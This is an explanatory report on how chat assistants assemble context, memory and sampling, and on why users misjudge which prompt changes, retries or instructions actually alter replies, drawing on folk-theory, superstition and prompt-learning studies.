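# Can Users Tell Which of Their Actions Changed an AI Assistant's Behavior?

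## How a reply is produced and what users believe about it

AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer requests in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Regular users try to steer an assistant by rewording requests, writing standing instructions, correcting or deleting what the product has stored about them, rating answers, and asking again when an answer disappoints. The next reply often looks different, but the user's action may not be the cause, even though it is natural to think so. The reply also depends on chance and on many other factors, most of which the user can't see from the chat window.

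### From message to reply

Suppose a user types "What can I cook tonight?" Months ago, they wrote a standing instruction asking for short answers. They also once mentioned being vegetarian, and the product saved that detail.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how a model is trained before people use it. Engineers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that hold what it learned. Engineers then adjust the weights using example answers and human judgments about which answers are better. Finally, they freeze the weights, so the model learns nothing more while people use it. As long as the provider keeps the same model in service, any difference between two replies must come from the text fed into the model, the software around it, or chance.

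The question about dinner may be a small part of the context, which is all the text fed into the model. The system prompt comes before the question and contains instructions from the provider or the app's developer, which users usually cannot read. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking in which these instructions take precedence over anything the user types. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. A developer can change the system prompt in moments because editing it requires no retraining.

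Custom instructions come next. The user writes them once, and the product adds them to later conversations. Neumann and colleagues describe a ranking that places these instructions at the bottom, below platform and developer instructions that the user can neither see nor change. The request for short answers therefore applies only to the extent that no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with it.

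The note about being vegetarian reaches the model differently. It is a memory, meaning information about the user that the product stores outside the model and adds to the context when the information appears relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a prompt that places system instructions first, then custom instructions, then the 20 stored memories with the highest similarity scores, though commercial products may arrange things differently. One version of the prompt instructs the model to use a memory where it is clearly relevant and not to force in unrelated ones. A more aggressive version allows the model to leave a memory out only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. The same saved fact could shape most answers under the second version and few under the first, even if the user did nothing differently.

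After the memories, the product adds the conversation so far, any search results or files it has fetched, and finally the new message. Added text can greatly affect the reply even though the model's weights don't change. Lin cites a result for GPT-4, now an old model, in which adding retrieved information to the prompt improved accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent.

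The model uses the whole context to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The software can always pick the most probable token, but assistants commonly use sampling, which makes the choice partly random, so two identical requests can produce different replies. A "temperature" setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be picked, and other settings exclude the least likely ones. Safety filters may block or replace the reply before the user sees it.

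Personalization is any change in replies that depends on who the user is or what the user did earlier. In the dinner example, it can come from the custom instructions, memory, or earlier turns of the same conversation. The user wrote or prompted all of that material, perhaps long ago, and may have forgotten most of it.

### Where each action enters the path

Because the parts are separate, the usual ways of steering an assistant can affect different things and take effect at different speeds.

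| What the user does | Part it touches | Earliest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | The new message in the context | The reply to that message |
| Writes a standing instruction | The custom instructions | The next conversation to which the product adds them |
| Corrects or deletes a memory | The product's store outside the model | The next reply for which the product would have retrieved that memory |
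| Rates a reply | Usually a log of feedback | A later training run or product change that uses the log, if there is one |
| Presses retry | Only the sampling, if the product resends the same context | The new reply, drawn from the same range of possible replies |

Rewording a prompt affects the reply most directly, which may be why people have so many beliefs about wording. The effects of memory edits are harder to trace. If a product adds only the 20 best-matching memories to the context, deleting the one ranked twenty-first changes nothing for that question, though it might for another. Deletion can also seem to fail because the user mentioned the same fact earlier in the conversation, and that sentence is still in the context.

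Ratings take the longest path to affecting an assistant's behavior. Lin's diagram of a deployed assistant places logs outside the model and marks them as material that a company may reuse for future training. A thumbs-down that takes this route cannot change the weights that produce the next reply, but it might contribute, along with many other people's ratings, to a later version of the model.

A user can retry a question in two ways. A retry button typically makes the assistant generate a new reply from the same context. Typing the question again in the same chat changes the context, which then also includes the first question and answer.

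### When an action counts as the cause

A route from action to reply shows only that an effect is possible. To say "my action changed the behavior" is to make a further claim, about a situation that did not occur: the distribution of replies would have differed without the action. By distribution is meant the whole range of replies the assistant could have given, each with its probability. In symbols, the action had an effect if

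P(reply | action, everything else) ≠ P(reply | no action, everything else)

where "everything else" covers the model version, the system prompt, the stored memories and the conversation so far. The definition refers to distributions because single replies vary anyway. If it asked only whether this reply differs from the last one, nearly everything a user did would count as a cause, including doing nothing.

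In the dinner example, the user has read that it helps to begin with "You are a professional chef", adds the phrase, and gets a recipe that sounds delicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives this user an appealing recipe 60 times in 100 without the phrase and 70 times in 100 with it. The phrase then has a real effect of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The rate of good outcomes with an action minus the rate without it is called the contingency, written ΔP. If the rate were instead 70 in 100 either way, ΔP would be zero, but the user could read the same delicious recipe and have the same grounds for believing that the phrase helped. Crediting the phrase would then be a superstitious attribution, which means giving one's own action credit for an outcome it did not affect.

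Nothing on the screen distinguishes the two cases. The user sees the reply generated with the phrase present, but not the reply the assistant would have given without it. Asking again without the phrase does not quite recover that missing reply, because each reply is a random draw and, in the same chat, the phrase is still there in the earlier turn. Something else may also have changed in the meantime, such as the system prompt or a newly saved memory. A change that coincides with the user's action and could explain the new behavior just as well is called a confounder.

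Someone with enough access to the system can get close to the missing comparison by ablation, which means generating many replies with and without one input, keeping the other inputs the same, and comparing the results. Most people will never do this for an everyday request such as a dinner recipe. Ablation would also expose a placebo control, a button or setting that appears to do something but has no effect on the output.

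### Folk theories, from news feeds to chatbots

People form folk theories, or informal explanations of how a system works, and act on them without waiting for such comparisons. Researchers studied folk theories about household technology well before they studied those about software. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* describes a 1986 study in which Willett Kempton identified two beliefs about the home thermostat. Some people treated it as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is roughly correct. Others treated it as a valve that lets more heat flow the further they turn it. The valve theory is wrong, but in some cases the people who held it used less energy. Because a false theory can still lead to a good outcome, a good outcome is weak evidence that the theory behind it is right.

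Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users about the News Feed, where an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts to show. Of these users, 62.5 percent did not know that the feed was filtered. They attributed the posts they missed to their own behavior, such as scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely, and often to friends choosing to leave them out.

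Eslami and colleagues could correct Facebook users' beliefs about their feeds because the hidden stories existed. Their tool, FeedVis, displayed every story that a participant's friends had posted beside the stories that the feed had shown. A chat assistant has no comparable set of withheld replies, since its answer to a differently worded question does not exist until somebody generates it. This puts chatbot users in a worse position than Facebook users. Yet even on Facebook, Eslami and colleagues wrote, users without clear feedback "cannot be sure of the results of their actions." The researchers mention teenagers who slipped product names into their posts because they believed the algorithm ranked commercial keywords higher.

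A later study, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, again drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users and collected ten folk theories of the feed. Some theories involved the user's own actions. Under the Personal Engagement Theory, the more a user interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts appear. Under the Control Panel Theory, hiding a post makes the feed show fewer like it. Other theories gave the user no role, such as the Randomness Theory, in which the feed picks some of its posts by chance. When the researchers asked participants how they would gain control of their feeds, Quartz reports, they used only the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. A theory helps people control the feed only if their actions have some effect under it, so people who want control have a reason to favor such theories, whatever the evidence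 for them.

*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes interviews with 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, aged 19 to 25, who arranged cards to show what they thought determined who saw their posts. The paper defines a folk theory as a set of guiding beliefs about the whole system, looser and wider than a mental model, which is closer to a functional blueprint. Of the participants, 89 percent drew on the platform itself, by noticing patterns in their feeds or watching what happened after they did something. Half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read elsewhere. Some took the existence of a feature as evidence of its importance. One participant had noticed a button for asking not to see similar content and inferred that the content of posts must be a key factor in the feed. This may be correct, but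 a user could make the same inference from a button that had no effect.

The researchers coded 60.7 percent of the theories as malleable, meaning that they changed when interviewers introduced new factors on extra cards, and 28.6 percent as rigid. They could not classify the rest. People with rigid theories tended to extrapolate from their own observation of the platform, with little outside influence. This pattern is tentative, since the study covered only 28 young people from around one university. If it holds more widely, experience may not sort true beliefs from false ones, because the people who held most firmly to their theories relied on observations that don't show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

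Researchers still apply the concept to feeds. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) drew explicit causal links between the algorithm's behavior and their own emotions. Researchers have also applied the concept, along with the related idea of mental models, to chatbots. An early example from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), reports interviews with 19 users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. Four thought of the process as a kind of magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight thought the system searches for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that generates each word in sequence with an element of chance. Only this last account includes sampling, so users who believe the system runs a search have little reason to expect that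 the same question might produce a different answer a minute later.

The belief that assistants search for their answers has lasted, and the products have become more like search engines. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a London university use Copilot inside a web browser. Participants most commonly thought that it runs a web search and summarizes the results. As the researchers remark, this was surprisingly close to the truth, since Copilot does give the model results from a Bing search. But many participants also wrongly expected the same question to get the same response at a later date if the underlying sources had not changed, because they did not account for the random sampling used to generate a reply.

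Users' beliefs about where their information goes also vary with the product. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Gemini and draw the flow of data. The researchers found four mental models. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT, whose add-ons then came from outside companies, than of Gemini, where Google supplied both the chatbot and the add-ons. They also trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more.

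*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with folk theories of chatbots. It used focus groups to examine how laypeople made sense of a technology whose workings they could not see. Their theories concerned a chatbot's knowledge (where it gets its information and how it turns this into an answer), its character (the qualities they perceived in it), and their expectations (what it should be able to do for them). Participants formed these theories by using chatbots and drawing conclusions from what happened, by comparing chatbots with familiar objects, and by interpreting terms such as "machine learning". The theories then shaped their strategies for dealing with the chatbot.

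Focus groups are good at revealing the range of people's beliefs and the reasoning behind them, but they cannot show how common each belief is, and they do not test whether strategies based on those beliefs work. A person who hears that a chatbot runs on "machine learning" could reasonably conclude that the machine is learning from them during the conversation. Everyday language does little to prevent that reading. In interviews in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and used words for human activities, such as "thinking".

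### Two opposite errors about memory

The belief that the machine is learning from its user falls within Lin's taxonomy, which sorts popular ideas about language models into six misconceptions: models are just autocomplete; they give the average of the internet; they only repeat memorized training text; they remember everything about the user, or nothing; fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core; and models either think like humans or understand nothing at all. Lin counts all six as folk theories, even though researchers and policymakers hold them too, because "folk" describes how people explain something rather than how educated they are. Each misconception contains some truth but conflates things that are separate in a working product.

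On memory the error comes in two opposite forms. Some people treat the assistant as what Lin calls an "ever-growing diary", which learns from every chat and keeps the user's secrets. Others have picked up the technical point that models are "stateless" and conclude that every reply starts from nothing, with any continuity a trick of the interface. Lin's correction is to ask where, in a given product, the information is, and he separates three layers:

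- Parametric memory is what the weights hold, a compressed and imperfect residue of the training data. It stays fixed during ordinary use.
- Contextual memory is whatever stands in the current context, including the conversation so far. It is available only while it still fits within the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once.
- External memory consists of logs, user profiles, saved facts and documents that the product keeps outside the model and selectively copies into the context.

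The diary theory is wrong about the parametric layer, because a chat does not change the model's weights as it goes along. The opposite theory overlooks the other two layers, through which something the user said ten minutes or ten months ago can affect the next reply. Both theories have some basis. Companies may reuse logs in later training, so a conversation can end up influencing a future model's weights, and a model given an empty context starts without any knowledge of the user.

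Lin's article is a conceptual argument with no data of its own. It explains how the systems work and what mistakes users can make about them, but only studies of users can show how common those mistakes are. It does suggest how each mistake would distort a person's sense of cause and effect. Suppose the vegetarian user scolded the assistant last week for a dull recipe, and tonight, in a new chat, gets a good one without meat. If the product saved nothing from the scolding, a user who believes the assistant keeps a diary of past chats will still credit the scolding and may scold again. A user who believes each chat starts from a blank slate may put the missing meat down to luck, when the product had copied the word "vegetarian" into the context before the model began its reply.

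## Retries: how chance variation teaches false lessons

A user who dislikes an answer will often change a few words and ask again. How much the user can learn from a better second answer depends on how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, even if the new words seem like the obvious explanation.

### Why the same request gets different replies

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain this variation with a toy example of an assistant handling a refund request. The model gives each possible next token a raw score. In the example there are only four candidates: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

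pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature, which widens the gaps between scores when it is low and narrows them when it is high. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the candidate whose share of that range contains it.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
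| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 68% |

The last column is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. At a temperature of 1, "look up the order" is clearly the most likely choice, but two identical runs will still pick different tokens slightly more than half the time. One early difference can affect everything that follows. Often only the phrasing changes, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that if the assistant can search the web or run code, the same small difference can lead to a different search query or action.

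The software gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who could fix the seed and everything else would get the same reply each time, but chat apps generally don't let users do this.

Fixing the seed, or always picking the most probable token, might still not make a commercial service give the same reply to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. That order can change with the number of requests the provider processes together in a batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a user who sends the same prompt twice may get different replies only because the provider batched each copy with different requests from other users. Willison (2025) quotes work from Thinking Machines Lab that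 identifies changes in server load, which change the batch size, as the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent output.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports tests on several models, chips and batch sizes in which rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore matters most when two or more continuations have similar probabilities. The differences can still add up over a long reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites tests in which a model's accuracy on the same questions fluctuated by double-digit percentages between runs, even at temperature zero.

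Many participants in the Copilot study expected a repeated question to get the same answer. A user who expects this has to attribute any difference between answers to something that changed, and the change they know about is their own wording.

### Comparing the two success rates

Suppose the user who asks for dinner recipes starts keeping a record. Ten requests begin with "You are a professional chef", and eight of those recipes are good. Five requests omit the phrase, and four of those recipes are good.

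| | Good recipes | Bad recipes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Without the phrase | 4 | 1 | 80% |

For this record, the contingency is zero:

ΔP = P(good | action) − P(good | no action) = 8/10 − 4/5 = 0

The phrase made no difference in this record. It may seem to have helped because eight good recipes came with it and only four without it, but the user also included the phrase twice as often as they left it out. To see that ΔP is zero, they would need to remember the failures and the recipes they got without the phrase, and they have little reason to pay attention to either.

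### Pigeons, lottery tickets and imaginary drugs

Psychologists have long studied mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes an experiment with eight hungry birds. A clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise about the cage, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

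Skinner thought each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived and so did it more often, which made another coincidence more likely. After the food stopped, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it had almost stopped hopping. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and argued that a few coincidences can sustain a ritual through many failures.

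Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and came to doubt this explanation. They recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked at the wall that held the food. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers made the food depend on pecking. If coincidence had created the habits, different birds should have ended up doing different things just before the food came.

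*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) also reported little variety. All four birds in the first experiment behaved almost identically, although they bobbed and stepped along the wall instead of pecking it. When the researchers moved the food to the middle of the floor in a large chamber, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the rituals probably develop from natural feeding behavior, which frequent food brings out. In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner remained "quite sure" of his original observation, having repeated it many times, often in front of an audience.

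The pigeons' behavior is therefore weak evidence that coincidence alone can create a ritual. The later studies suggest a different comparison with chatbot users. People rephrase themselves when another person misunderstands them, and they may bring this habit to a chatbot without any reward for it. Coincidental successes could then help sustain the habit.

Ellen Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied people in situations they could not influence. She defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. She predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that shared features with tasks of skill: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In one study, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one. Those who had chosen wanted nearly 4.5 times as much money to sell their ticket,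 according to *Deployment of Personal Luck*. In another, people could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Clark and Wohl (2021) report that 64 percent of the more involved participants kept their original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the less involved.

Rewording a prompt involves choice, effort and familiar language, so Langer's theory would predict that users overestimate what rewording achieves. But her lottery result may not be reliable. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) note that her paper has more than 5,000 citations and that many scholars accept its claim about choice as fact. In their own experiments, however, choosing between options with equal odds rarely made people feel more likely to win. A blog post, *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kuhberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, whose four experiments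 all failed to replicate the findings of Langer and others.

Contingency experiments are closer to what happens in a chat, because participants have to judge cause and effect from a series of outcomes. In experiments by the psychologist Helena Matute and colleagues, participants see one fictitious patient after another and decide whether to give each of them a drug. The patients are equally likely to recover with or without it, so ΔP is zero, but many participants still conclude that the drug works. The illusion is stronger when more patients recover and when participants give the drug more often.

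Both conditions make the action and the good outcome occur together more often. Suppose that 80 percent of an assistant's replies are good and that a user includes a useless phrase in 90 requests out of 100. On average, 72 good replies will follow the phrase and only 8 will come without it. If instead 20 percent of the replies were good and the user included the phrase half the time, there would be 10 good replies with the phrase and 10 without it. ΔP is zero in both cases, but the first record makes the phrase look much better. Chat assistants usually give acceptable answers, and people who trust a phrase tend to use it, so their records will often look like the first one. A user who includes the phrase every time has no replies without it for comparison.

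### The retry trap

Retrying also makes useless changes look effective, because users try again after a bad reply and stop after a good one.

Suppose that an assistant succeeds at a certain kind of task 50 percent of the time. After each failure the user rewords the request, and the rewording has no effect at all. Half of the tasks succeed on the first attempt. Another quarter succeed on the first retry, an eighth on the second and a sixteenth on the third:

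0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375

So about 44 percent of all tasks succeed within three retries, right after a change of wording, and the user may well credit that change. Only about 6 percent are still unsolved. To the user, rewording seems to have fixed seven out of every eight tasks that failed at first.

Comparing results before and after the change makes this worse. The user only rewords after a failure, so the original wording has a success rate of zero in the tasks where they reworded it. Each new wording succeeds half the time. Resending the original wording would have worked just as often, but rewording appears to have raised the success rate by 50 percentage points. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does.

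The same thing happens when replies vary in quality instead of passing or failing. If the user retries only when a reply falls in the worst quarter of those the assistant would give to that request, a new reply to the same words will be better 87.5 percent of the time.

For a success rate of p and up to three retries, the share of tasks that end in a misleading success is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁴. This share peaks at about 47 percent, when the assistant succeeds a little over a third of the time, and falls to about 20 percent at a success rate of 80 percent and about 10 percent at 90 percent. Users of better models should therefore be misled less often on easy tasks, but they can still be misled on hard tasks and on matters of taste where the first reply is often not what they wanted.

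These figures assume every attempt has the same chance of success. In real chats, some requests fail every time because the model can't do what the user wants. When a user rewords a request in the same chat, the failed answer also stays in the context, which could help or hurt the next answer.

Research on text chat shows people retrying in ways that could teach them false lessons. In one real conversation from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, then sent nearly the same request again with the word "Best" added. The paper classes this as a new attempt without feedback, because the user showed dissatisfaction but gave the assistant nothing useful to act on. If the second answer was better, the user could easily have concluded that adding "Best" had helped.

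Many follow-up requests are more specific than this. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4 percent of people who used the chat in a creative assistant reformulated their requests (this figure is unrelated to the 44 percent above). Most of these reformulations asked for a particular change to something the assistant had made, such as making it bluer. A user who asks for more blue and gets it has good reason to think the request worked. The trap is mainly a danger when a user makes a vague change and hopes the result will be better overall.

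Users often credit their rewording when answers improve. ChatGPT users interviewed for *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) said they got more accurate and detailed answers by refining their prompts and adding context. "Sometimes I have to refine my prompts multiple times," one said. They may well be right, since added context gives the model information it lacked. But people who keep refining until they are satisfied will always find that the last version worked, so their experience can't show how much the refining helped.

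Participants in the Copilot study by Seymour and colleagues also learned to write prompts mainly by trial and error. Almost all had a strategy, but the strategies often conflicted. Some believed in giving as much description as possible, others in being brief and direct. Learning from chance successes would produce conflicting rules like these, although the rules might also suit different tasks. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants frequently blamed their own wording, just as others credited wording for successes.

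### How many replies a fair test needs

A user could avoid the trap by ablation, comparing many replies with and without the change. The number of replies they would need depends on the size of the effect. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. For two versions of a prompt with success rates p₁ and p₂, each version then needs about n replies:

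n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 percent standards.

| Success rates to tell apart | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,570 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 70% | about 93 |
| 50% and 80% | about 39 |
| 50% and 90% | about 20 |

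Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it. In the earlier dinner example, the chef phrase raised the success rate from 60 to 70 percent. To establish that, the user would need about 360 recipes with the phrase and another 360 without it. They would also have to judge every recipe by the same standard, which is difficult for someone who believes in the phrase and knows which recipes used it.

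Small tests are easy to misread. Suppose two wordings both succeed half the time and a user tries each five times. In about one test in three, one wording will beat the other by at least two successes, such as four to two. A small test also can't show that a phrase has no effect. The record of eight out of ten against four out of five gave a ΔP of zero, but with so few replies the phrase could still have a substantial effect in either direction.

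Users can detect very large effects with hardly any testing. Asking for an answer in French raises the chance of getting one from almost zero to almost 100%, so a couple of tries are enough to show that the request works. People should therefore be fairly good at learning which requests change an answer's language, length or format. They have much weaker evidence about phrases that are supposed to make answers slightly smarter or more careful.

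### Separating luck from skill in image generation

Researchers have studied retries in most detail with image generators, because they can score an image by how closely it resembles a target. The main studies use data collected in 2023 from models that are now old. But users faced the same basic problem as users of a chat assistant, since the model did not learn from them and its output varied by chance.

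Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, gathered prompts from the public chat server of the image generator Midjourney. They sorted these into 107,051 threads, each containing one user's attempts to make a particular image. They also counted "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which are popular online but add no clear content to the scene. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, prompts grew longer as the thread went on. The share of magic words dropped at first and then rose.

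Midjourney answered each prompt with four images, and satisfied users could ask for a larger version of one. Magic words made up 10.9 percent of the words in prompts that led to such a request and 9.6 percent in the others. This small difference doesn't show that the magic words helped, because keen users might both include more of these words and enlarge more images. The researchers found evidence that users were filling in missing details and adapting to a style of language that suited the model. Some users may have added a popular word, had a lucky result and kept the word. The threads aren't enough to rule this out, because they don't include the images the same prompts would have produced without the magic words.

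In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) removed chance by fixing the random seed of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the same prompt always produced the same image. Players of their online game made 51,026 attempts to recreate a target image and saw a similarity score after each one. Only a change of wording could change the score. Players' edits raised it 48.6 percent of the time, left it about the same 10.2 percent of the time, and lowered it about 41 percent of the time.

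The average score nevertheless rose from 51.9 out of 100 for players' first prompts to 70.3 for their last. Players could use the score to build on the edits that worked and abandon the others. Someone using an ordinary chat assistant gets no score, and chance can make a bad edit look good. Even the players' scores were limited evidence, because an edit that improves the image with one seed might make it worse with another.

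Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, kept the image generators' randomness and measured it. In December 2023 they gave people 25 minutes to reproduce one of 15 target images as closely as possible, making at least ten attempts. Participants earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8. The final sample contained 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems: the older generator DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting every prompt first. Participants did not know which system they had.

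Participants saw only one image from each attempt. The researchers later generated many more images from each prompt to measure how good its results were on average, which let them separate the quality of a prompt from the luck of a single draw. In an analysis they preregistered before collecting the data, they called an image lucky if its similarity to the target was more than 0.45 standard deviations above the average for its prompt, and unlucky if it was more than 0.45 standard deviations below.

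People who got a lucky image tended to build on the prompt that produced it. They wrote longer prompts on their next attempt than unlucky people did, changed less, and more often repeated the whole previous prompt with something added. Yet only chance had made the lucky prompts look better. Jahani and colleagues call this an "intuitive but potentially suboptimal" way to learn.

The lucky group also did better than the unlucky group on the next attempt, probably because building on an earlier prompt was usually a good strategy in this task, and participants who did more of it generally got better results. If so, bad luck did more harm than good luck, because it led people to move away from prompts that were just as good as the lucky group's.

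The effect was small and did not last. An increase in luck of one standard deviation added about 0.3 words to the next prompt, and the luck of someone's first image made no consistent difference to their later results in the session. Most of the clear differences were between the lucky and unlucky groups, while comparisons with people who had average luck were often inconclusive. The analysis also covers only what people typed, so they may have built on a lucky prompt without believing that its wording was special. The task used only images, which people could quickly compare with a target. Text replies take longer to judge and often have no target, so luck could matter less or more there.

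The group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote had another source of confusion. DALL-E 3 rewrote developers' prompts by default, and participants weren't told about it. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning. This group still did better than the group using DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58 percent of the advantage that DALL-E 3 otherwise gave (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 76 percent). It could also have spoiled participants' own experiments, because GPT-4 might have put back a word that someone had deleted to see what would happen.

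Participants still learned from trial and error. The average similarity score rose by about 0.001 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and about 0.002 with DALL-E 3. These gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but over ten attempts the gain with DALL-E 3 roughly equaled the average difference between the two generators (0.0164). Luck can't explain the improvement, because the researchers scored each prompt by its average over ten images. They also report that people's best attempts beat their first ones, but this is weaker evidence because the best of ten attempts can't be worse than the first.

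People also learned how to use the particular model they had. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer on average. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got about half (51 percent) of the total improvement. The other half came from the different prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3. Those prompts gave no significant benefit in DALL-E 2, so people had apparently adapted to something real about the newer model.

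One mistake was large enough that participants corrected it almost at once. The researchers had told them that the generator would not remember earlier prompts, but on the second attempt many people referred back to the first one anyway, and scores fell. From the third attempt onward they mostly stopped doing so, and scores recovered. Subtler lessons were harder to draw, even for the researchers, who had more than 300,000 images. They showed that people's prompts had improved, but they did not identify which kinds of change had improved them.

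## Instructions and phrasing: popular rules and what tests show

A user who wants a dinner recipe might write, "Please act as a professional chef and answer in French, in under 100 words." Popular advice about prompts combines requests whose results users can see, such as the language and length, with phrases that are supposed to improve the answer, such as "please" and the chef role. A user who has seen an assistant switch to French on request may reasonably expect it to become more accurate on request too.

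### Instructions with visible effects

Requests about language, length and format usually work because developers train assistants on many examples of instructions paired with replies that obey them. After "answer in French", an assistant is far more likely to produce French words than English ones.

Even plain instructions sometimes fail. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to give only the final answer to math questions and show no working. A third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, the length of a few words.

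An instruction with a visible effect can also have a hidden one. Models tend to solve problems more accurately when they write out their working, so demanding brevity can cause mistakes. Ariel and colleagues tested the commercial model Qwen4-Max with its built-in reasoning switched off. On competition math, it scored 16.0 percentage points higher when they asked it to reason step by step than when they forced it to answer within a few words. When they asked for a short answer without forcing one, the gap was only 2.7 points, because the model usually wrote out its working anyway. A user who asks for one-line answers and gets them would see the shorter replies but could easily miss the extra errors. This should matter less with the newest assistants, which reason before they reply.

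### Why standing instructions fade or fail

An instruction that worked at the start of a conversation may stop working later. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the product may drop or summarize the oldest messages, and the instruction may be lost. Even if it stays in the context, a growing amount of other text also influences the model, including the assistant's own replies. For example, if the user asked for short answers but the assistant has given a few long ones, the model may continue that pattern.

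An instruction can also conflict with a higher-ranking one. For example, a user may ask for medical information without warnings when the hidden system prompt requires them. The user sees only that the warnings keep appearing, and may keep rewording the request even though no wording would work.

Long lists of rules cause a different problem. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher named Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and checked the replies with a program. By 80 rules, almost no reply followed all of them, regardless of how the rules were formatted or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. The models could still have followed most of the rules in each reply. A model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of 10 rules in about 60 percent of replies (0.95¹⁰) but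 all of 80 rules in under 2 percent (0.95⁸⁰).

The decline isn't always this smooth. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment with 20 models and up to 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of rules, then declined more sharply. A user who keeps adding custom instructions might therefore see an old one stop working and not suspect that adding a new one caused it.

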